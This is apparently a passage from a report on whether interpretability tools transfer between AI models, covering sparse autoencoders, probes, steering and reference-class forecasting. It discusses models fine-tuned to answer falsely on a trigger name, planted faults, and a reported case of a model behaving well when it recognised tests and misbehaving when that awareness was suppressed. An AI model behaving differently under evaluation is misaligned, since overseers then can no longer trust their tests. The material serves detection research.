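Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further, so the chat model starts with the base model's weights. In 2024, researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, still worked on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The reconstructions explained 61% of the variance in the activations and raised the model's loss by 0.10, compared with 69% and 0.08 for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself.

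These figures leave out fewer than 1% of the tokens, mainly start-of-text markers and line breaks, which have unusually large activations. With those tokens included, the old autoencoder explained only 32% of the variance. Training it on another 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, whereas training one from scratch had taken 800 million tokens. The transfer failed on an early Gemma model with 2 billion weights, whose base and chat versions differ more than usual.

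An engineer can thus often keep using the same dictionary after fine-tuning a model, with little loss in reconstruction quality. But reconstruction scores don't measure whether the latents' descriptions are still accurate. If fine-tuning changes which texts produce activations along a latent's direction, its description will be wrong even if reconstruction is as good as before.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and its chat-tuned version, with a direction in each model for every latent. Researchers can then look for concepts that changed or appeared during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied artifacts that the sparsity requirement introduces into these dictionaries in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Such artifacts can make a concept that both models share appear to exist only in the chat model,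 so apparent chat-only concepts need a separate check.

### Mapping directions between models

Models of different sizes have residual streams of different lengths, so a direction from one can't be used in the other as it is. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between models from the same family:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

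where h_A and h_B are the activations of the two models on the same text, and P and b are learned. Fitting the map requires ordinary text but no labels.

In a test of a map between the two models' activations, GPT-2 small ran the first half of its layers and GPT-2 medium finished the calculation from the mapped activations. The combination had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. It therefore performed almost as well as the small model but gained none of the larger model's advantage.

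The researchers also mapped whole sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones. The mapped autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model. One reason is that they can only detect and write directions that came from the smaller model's residual stream. They were more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, starting from a mapped autoencoder took 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch to reach an explained variance of about 90%.

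Probes transferred more consistently than steering directions. Across eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on the larger model. Mapped directions meant to make Gemma 2 answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for common languages.

A latent's description can become incomplete when the latent is mapped to another model. In GPT-2 small, one latent turned off an attention head by making it attend to the first token, which has little effect. After being mapped to GPT-2 medium, the latent still turned off a head, but it also activated attention, which a researcher relying on the old label "turns off attention" would have missed.

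#### Separate rules for probes and steering

Transferring a probe between models takes a different calculation from transferring a steering vector. Suppose model B stores the same two quantities as model A but doubles the first, so (a₁, a₂) becomes (2a₁, a₂). A steering vector (1, 1) in A should become (2, 1) in B, because a step of 1 in A's first entry corresponds to a step of 2 in B's. But a probe (1, 1), which computes a₁ + a₂ in A, should become (0.5, 1) in B, because halving the doubled first entry gives the same sum.

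Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to models from three families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text, mostly Wikipedia sentences and halves of sentences, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others, for twelve cases in total. They compared each mapped direction with one computed in the target model from labelled examples.

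The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance, a mapped probe that keeps 85% of that margin scores 0.90. Mapped steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, less than the corresponding mapped probe in 11 of the 12 cases.

The evidence for a difference between probing and steering is weaker than "11 of 12" suggests. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and the twelve cases aren't independent because they share three models. The probe scores have a ceiling of 1, which makes losses look small. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

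Calculating these percentages required labelled examples and a newly fitted probe in the target model. An engineer who transfers a probe to avoid that work will not know how much of its accuracy it kept, and the figure may fall outside the range found for two concepts in three models.

### Recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are recent recurrent designs that compress their input into a fixed-size state. They lack ordinary attention heads but have a residual stream, so interpretability tools that need only the residual stream can still run on them.

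In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) refitted three procedures from transformer research to Mamba and RWKV.

The first procedure steered models with a difference in means. On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in some models, including transformers. RWKV responded less than Llama 2, but more consistently.

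The researchers also steered the recurrent state directly, which a transformer doesn't have. This worked too, but the effect of steering the state and the stream together was less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the stream already alters the state.

Another procedure, the tuned lens, reads the model's provisional prediction from a middle layer. The simplest method applies the unembedding early, as if the remaining layers did nothing, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. The idea came partly from Alain and Bengio's probes in image classifiers, so it had already moved from vision to transformers. On Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth and beat the uncorrected ones at every layer, as they do in transformers.

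For the last test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and truthfully when "Alice" did. They trained probes for the correct answer on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The difference-in-means probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, averaged over eleven tasks. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

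The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on text sentiment but only about 0.5, no better than guessing, on two arithmetic tasks. The transformer's probe also did very well on sentiment and barely beat guessing on the same two arithmetic tasks. In this experiment, a probe's success varied much more with the task than with the architecture.

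Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box" on recurrent models. This is true of the procedures, but the researchers made new vectors, lenses and probes for these models and measured how well each one worked. They did not test circuit-finding methods, which depend more on the details of the architecture.

#### Matching latents in Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers and recurrent models learn the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M and of a similarly sized Mamba model that had been trained on the same text. For each Pythia latent, they looked for the Mamba latent whose activations correlated with it most over a million tokens.

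The best matches between autoencoder features in Pythia and Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture thus lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity, so the comparison depended on a tool that doesn't rely on neurons.

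The 0.74 probably overstates how similar the two models are. Each Pythia latent was compared with about 590,000 Mamba latents, 24,576 in each of 24 layers. The closest matches were mostly latents that respond to a single token, and Heap and colleagues found such latents in transformers with random weights. A random network would have shown how much of the similarity comes from the text, but the main comparison did not include one. More complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, though two latents can respond to the same theme and still differ in how strongly they respond to each example.

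The 0.81 figure for a single model also depends on the matching method. When researchers paired latents one to one between two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random initializations, only 30% had a close counterpart. A developer who retrains an autoencoder may therefore have to describe most of its latents again, even if the language model hasn't changed.

Later comparisons disagree about what such matches show. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports strong universality between Mamba and a smaller Pythia model, apart from some latents that may help Mamba reset its state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba and transformer circuits have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their function, so two units can be active on the same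 words while the models use them for different purposes.

*Towards Universality* found an induction circuit in Mamba with much the same structure as the one in transformers. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, because a small convolution mixes neighbouring tokens first. In the sequence "pond brick seven lamp pond", information about "brick" may enter the state at "seven". A researcher who patched the state only at "brick", as she might in a transformer, could wrongly conclude that Mamba had not stored the word.

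### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which every token is masked and fills in the tokens over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. It may mask some of its guesses again and revise them. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and trained matching autoencoders on the ordinary models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

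Sparse autoencoders for the diffusion language models Dream and LLaDA kept the usual TopK design but required two new choices. The first was which activations to train on. An ordinary language model's activations come from visible text, but a diffusion model also has activations at masked positions, so one autoencoder was trained on masked positions and another on visible ones. The second was how to steer a model that revisits the same text many times. The latent's direction was added at each of 30 steps, to every position in Dream and only to masked positions in LLaDA.

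In the deepest layer tested, steering scored 0.38 on Dream with the better of the two autoencoders and −0.02 on Qwen. The score combines the increase in the intended concept with the change in fluency. In one middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, 0.14 to 0.11. The researchers used the same range of steering strengths for both models but steered Dream at every step, so part of its advantage may come from the number of interventions.

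Replacing an ordinary model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them normally raises the loss, and a small rise is taken as evidence that the autoencoder is faithful to the model. In the early layers of both diffusion models, however, the loss sometimes fell. A reconstruction that improves the predictions has changed the model's computation, so a low loss in those layers is poor evidence of faithfulness.

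Mixture-of-experts models cause a similar difficulty for activation patching. Each of their expert layers contains several networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that patching an activation in one layer may change which experts the routers pick in later layers. Suppose a patch raises the score of "Paris" by 3, but by only 1 when the researcher forces the later layers to keep their original experts. Most of the increase then came from the change of experts. Patching runs on such a model without modification, but a researcher who interprets the increase of 3 as she would in an ordinary transformer will misjudge what the activation contributes.

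### Back to image models

Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, and researchers then took them back to vision. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the network in which Olah and colleagues had studied circuits. She tested the results by reusing the drawn curves and tuning plots from 2020. She also sampled photographs from ten levels of each latent's activation range, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown with the language model BERT that the strongest examples can be misleading.

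Gorton had to adapt the training to InceptionV1. The model produces activations at many positions in each photograph, and most are small because they come from the background, so she sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. She also trained separate dictionaries on the parallel branches that make up some layers, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it. Later experiments on a whole layer contradicted this, since even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and gives examples of features that are spread across layers.

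One neuron that Olah's group had found responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two latents that each responded to one of the curves and a third that still responded to both. As she increased the sparsity penalty, the mixed latent weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the mixed latent was a flaw in the dictionary. She presents her results as examples rather than a systematic study.

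#### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches and treats each patch as a token. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and described 6,600 latents by hand. Neurons in vision transformers are more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated the latents easier to interpret than the neurons. People could make sense of the early latents only by looking at single patches. For example, one latent detects L-shaped corners but does not respond if the corner falls across two patches.

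Researchers also found curve detectors in these models. In one model's second layer, latents for different angles together cover the full circle. The researchers traced a later curve detector back through latents for lines to latents for colour contrast, the same progression that Cammarata and colleagues, among others, had described in InceptionV1. Here the finding carried over from a convolutional network to a transformer, although researchers needed latents instead of neurons to see it.

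The method for finding circuits was harder to transfer. In language models, researchers often use a form of attribution patching to choose the latents for a circuit. But a photograph has hundreds of patches, while a language prompt may have a dozen tokens, and the gradients of vision transformers are noisy. Kim's group therefore averaged each latent over all patches and followed only the residual stream, without modelling attention. They also selected latents by their effect on those already in the circuit, and corrected the gradients. The table shows how much of the class score the circuits reproduced in the model trained on labelled photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

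| Method | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| Basic version | 23.0% | 64.9% |
| With the new selection rule | 26.3% | 74.2% |
| With corrected gradients as well | 61.4% | 94.1% |

The basic version worked much better with latents than with neurons, but it left about a third of the score unexplained. The full method reached 85.1% and 82.3% on the other two models. As with circuits in language models, these percentages depend on what replaces the removed parts, here each latent's median activation. The full method improved less over the basic version on a stricter test, in which the researchers turned off a circuit's latents in one layer and measured how far the activations of its later latents fell. The average drop was 54.5% with the full method, 46.9% with the basic version and 35.6% in a random circuit.

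They also tested the method on known shortcuts in seven ImageNet classes. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, for example, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti latent. For each class, the researchers removed the latent for the misleading feature and measured how well the model could tell real examples of the class from pictures with only that feature. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method that analyses the class's entire training set, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. This validates the tool on the model the researchers used it on, which results from a language model could not do. It doesn't show that someone who knew nothing about the graffiti would have found it, because other researchers had already reported these shortcuts.

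## Forecasting whether a tool will work on the next model

Suppose an engineer has a probe that detected deliberately false answers in last year's model, and she wants to know whether it will work on the new one. She can take what psychologists call the inside view and reason from the details of the case, such as how similar the two architectures are. She can also take the outside view and start from how often interpretability tools have kept working on a new model. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

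### Choosing the past cases

The outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman uses the example of guessing a woman's height. If one knows only which city she lives in, the best guess is the average for women there. If one then learns that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team, one should adjust the guess. In the same way, the engineer would start from the success rate of past tools and adjust it for what she knows about her probe.

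Kahneman adds that the class must be properly chosen, which is difficult because every case belongs to many classes. The engineer's tool belongs to the classes of linear probes, tools moved between two versions of a model, and deception detectors, and the success rates in these classes may be very different. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. The engineer therefore can't avoid it by calling her estimate a personal judgement, but she can try several classes and see how much the estimate changes.

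### Scores for six methods

The table below covers the four things that can carry over from vision to language models: the procedure, its validity, the findings and the tests. The scores are judgements made for this report, and a reader could defend different ones. "Findings" means general structure, such as neurons with one clear meaning, because specific findings such as curve detectors can't carry over to a language model. Saliency maps have no score for findings because each map describes a single input.

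The last two rows of the table turn the counts into estimates with a formula known as Laplace's rule:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule adds one success and one failure to the observed cases. With no cases it gives 0.5, and with six successes in six cases it gives 0.88 instead of 1. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand and that the cases are independent.

| Method | Procedure | Validity | Findings | Tests |
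|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Yes: needs only gradients | Partly: accuracy depends on the formula and the model | – | Partly: easier to pass on text |
| Feature visualization | Partly: token search replaced pixel steps | Partly: corrects some descriptions, but runs disagree | No: the clearest neuron was an exception | Partly: people rated prompts instead of predicting activations |
| Strongest examples | Yes: same steps on text | No: descriptions miss many activating inputs | No: few neurons have one clear meaning | Partly: text has no labelled pixels |
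| Circuits | Partly: attention needed new mathematics | Partly: interventions confirm some circuits | Partly: circuits exist, but with different parts | Partly: scores depend on how researchers remove the rest |
| Sparse dictionaries | Yes: almost the same mathematics | Partly: interventions confirm some latents | Partly: patterns have names, but change with dictionary size | Partly: several scores barely separate trained from random models |
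| Linear probes | Yes: needs only activations and labels | Yes: detects named concepts in new text | Yes: many concepts have a direction | Partly: probes can memorize words |
| Estimate if "partly" is a success | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Estimate if "partly" is a failure | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Neither sparse dictionaries nor linear probes began with image models, so neither is a clear example of a method moving from image models to language models.

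No test carried over from vision models to language models without a change or a new weakness. A good score on last year's test may therefore mean less on this year's model.

### How the estimate moves

Validity matters most to the engineer, and its estimate is either 0.75 or 0.25, depending on how she counts partial successes. Changing the reference class has a smaller effect:

| Cases | "Partly" is a success | "Partly" is a failure |
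|---|---|---|
| Six methods, vision to language | 5 of 6, estimate 0.75 | 1 of 6, estimate 0.25 |
| Four families of methods, vision to language | 3 of 4, estimate 0.67 | 1 of 4, estimate 0.33 |
| Five tests between language models | 4 of 5, estimate 0.71 | 1 of 5, estimate 0.29 |

The second row counts each family of related methods once, using the score of its weaker member. Feature visualization and strongest examples form one family because both describe a unit by what activates it. Circuits and sparse dictionaries form another because recent circuits consist of dictionary features.

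The third row covers tests of existing tools on another version or size of language model, instead of the vision-to-language cases. Neuron descriptions failed to carry over to retrained copies. Moving sparse autoencoders from a base model to its chat version partly worked, as did mapping them to a larger model. Mapping steering directions also partly worked, and mapping probes succeeded.

The choice of class changes the estimate by at most 0.08 within a column, while the treatment of partial successes changes it by 0.33 to 0.50. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether a partial success meets the engineer's needs. A probe that keeps most of its accuracy may be good enough as a rough filter that picks out answers for people to check, but it fails if it has to catch nearly every false answer by itself.

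How well a mapped tool works can also depend on the text researchers use to fit the map. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a sentiment probe between 110 ordered pairs of language models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The target models' own probes were right 89.5% of the time on average. Mapped probes were right 81.7% of the time when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, and 89.6% when the researchers added 256 unlabelled film reviews. When the map was fitted only on maths problems, accuracy fell to 57.5%, not far above guessing.

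They also transferred a direction that helps to pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. On the science questions of the ARC dataset, the map fitted to ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the improvement that the target model's own direction gave. Recovery was low because the map had been fitted only to questions, including 600 from ARC, while the direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. When the researchers added unlabelled examples with answers, recovery rose to 88%.

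Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score, which measures how much of a tool's direction lies along directions in which activations from the map's training texts vary. Suppose the tool is (3, 4), which has length 5, and those activations vary only in the first entry. Ignoring a small correction, the map can carry over only (3, 0), so the coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. The calculation needs no labels, so the engineer could do it before deciding whether to rely on a mapped probe. However, these pairs of models differ in family and size and are not successive releases of one product.

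### How much the past cases are worth

Even if one accepts every score, six cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, five successes in six give a 90% interval of about 0.48 to 0.95 for the underlying rate.

The cases also depend on one another. Researchers tested several of the methods on the same few models. They also usually describe the latents in a sparse dictionary from their strongest examples, so a fault in one of these two methods affects the other. If all six methods tended to succeed or fail together, they would carry about as much information as a single case, and the estimate would be 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure.

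The record probably omits methods that researchers tried and abandoned. Three more failures, all unpublished, would lower the estimates for validity from 0.75 to 0.55 and from 0.25 to 0.18. Published successes can be selective too. Sharkey and colleagues use "streetlight interpretability" to describe studying tasks chosen because they are simple to define and analyse, and they report that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that researchers often validate a method on only a handful of very specific examples, and calls for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks.

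Another reason to distrust the favourable scores is that a method's flaws can take years to be found. Geirhos and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in which researchers introduce a method, others show its severe limitations, and someone develops an improved version. The randomization tests came five years after Simonyan's paper on saliency maps. Borowski's group compared feature visualization's pictures with ordinary photographs three years after the 2017 version of the method appeared. A forecaster in 2016 would probably have given saliency maps a much better score than they deserve today, and some scores in the table may look equally generous in a few years.

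Later evidence can also raise a score. Optimizing text for a single neuron worked badly on BERT in 2020, but a different search made it workable on a larger model in 2024. If the engineer had written the method off after the BERT results, she would have mistaken a problem with the 2020 search procedure for proof that the goal was out of reach.

### How different the next model will be

Moving to a new generation of language models usually changes much less than moving from images to text did. The input is still tokens, and most models still have a residual stream. On this view, forecasts based on the vision-to-language cases are too pessimistic, and tests between language models are more relevant. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly expects that, if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will look broadly like current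 language models. The team considers studying the current frontier a fairly robust strategy even if the technology later changes.

The team reports that most existing tools already struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many steps of action in complex environments. It doesn't conclude that these tools will keep working. The team had also expected probes built on sparse autoencoder latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that people can interpret should be more robust. This was a plausible inside view, but it proved mostly false when researchers tested it.

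A model's behavior can change a lot even when its architecture changes little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's alignment tests, which seemed to be an improvement on earlier models. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of that behavior, but the team doubts this.

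This case supports both sides. An old test became misleading on a new model, even though the new model was still a transformer. But a simple steering vector, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, still worked on the new model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The risk for the engineer is that the model behaves differently during testing than in use, so her probe could pass every test and still fail after deployment.

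A larger change would come from models that reason in vectors instead of written words. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have nothing to read, and a probe trained on activations from written reasoning might have to work on a new kind of activation. Google DeepMind calls detecting deception in such models extremely important but says it is hard to study productively now, because nobody knows what form the models will take. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites early studies that found problems with proposed explanations of these hidden reasoning steps, because the steps often didn't cause the model's answer.

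Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied networks to fruit flies and mice, from which biologists have learned things that apply to other species. But they warn that work on toy models, or on selected tasks in larger models, may encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. They observe that interpretability had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice.

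*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. Amodei bets strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He could be right even if few individual tools succeed, since a field can advance by replacing the ones that fail. His bet therefore gives the engineer some reason to expect better probes, but little reason to trust an old one.

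### Checking a tool on the new model

An estimate between 0.25 and 0.75 can't replace a test. One might object that programs will soon rebuild and reinterpret every tool for each new model, so nobody will need to forecast transfer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike, if only to make sense of the results. The engineer also has a more immediate need, because a rebuilt probe can be wrong too. Four checks cover the main failures in the record:

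1. **Compare with random models.** Run the randomization test on the whole procedure, using copies of the new model with random weights.
2. **Plant a known answer.** Train a fault into several copies of the new model and see whether the tool finds it. Include copies without the fault to count false alarms.
3. **Try a simple baseline.** Give the same task to a cheaper method, such as counting words, asking the model directly or reading its written reasoning.
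4. **Predict new cases.** Write down what the tool implies about inputs of a different kind, or about the effect of an intervention, before looking at the result.

The planted faults need to vary. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes tests of four interpretability techniques on 61 models with planted quirks, built using seven training methods and two base architectures. How easily the techniques could expose a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had trained it into the model, even when the models showed the quirk equally often. The ranking of training methods from easy to hard rarely held for another architecture or another kind of quirk. A probe that finds one planted fault may therefore have been tested on an easy one. The paper recommends varying the training method, the data and the base model, and including models that learned the quirk by imitating another model,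 since these were harder to interpret.

New test cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Interventions also need to be tested on cases that differ in this way. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment with 270 small models that classify strings of parentheses. Removing a component had effects on familiar data that were only weakly correlated with its effects on unfamiliar data.

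Suppose the engineer applies these checks to her probe (the numbers are invented). She retrains it on the new model, and it separates false answers from true ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. The same procedure never scores above 0.85 on 20 copies of the model with random weights, so the model's training accounts for some of the score. She then fine-tunes ten copies of the trained model to give false answers on certain topics, using several training methods, and ten more to answer truthfully. The probe flags eight of the copies trained to give false answers and one of the truthful ones.

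The baseline is a second language model that reads the answers and the written reasoning. It scores 0.95 on the original data, slightly better than the probe, so she has little reason yet to keep the probe. For the last check, she collects false answers whose written reasoning shows no sign of deception, and predicts that the probe will score at least 0.80 on them. It scores 0.84, while the baseline drops to 0.60. The probe is worth keeping for such cases, although she would not have learned this from the original data. If the new model recognizes her examples as tests, the result may not hold in real use, so she should also check a sample of real conversations.

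If her company repeats these checks for all its tools whenever it replaces a model, it will build a better reference class than the history of vision research. With 31 of 40 tools succeeding, Laplace's rule gives a 32/42, or 0.76, chance of success. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, though statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. The company could plan for about a quarter of its tools to fail on the next model, but it would still have to test each one to find out which.
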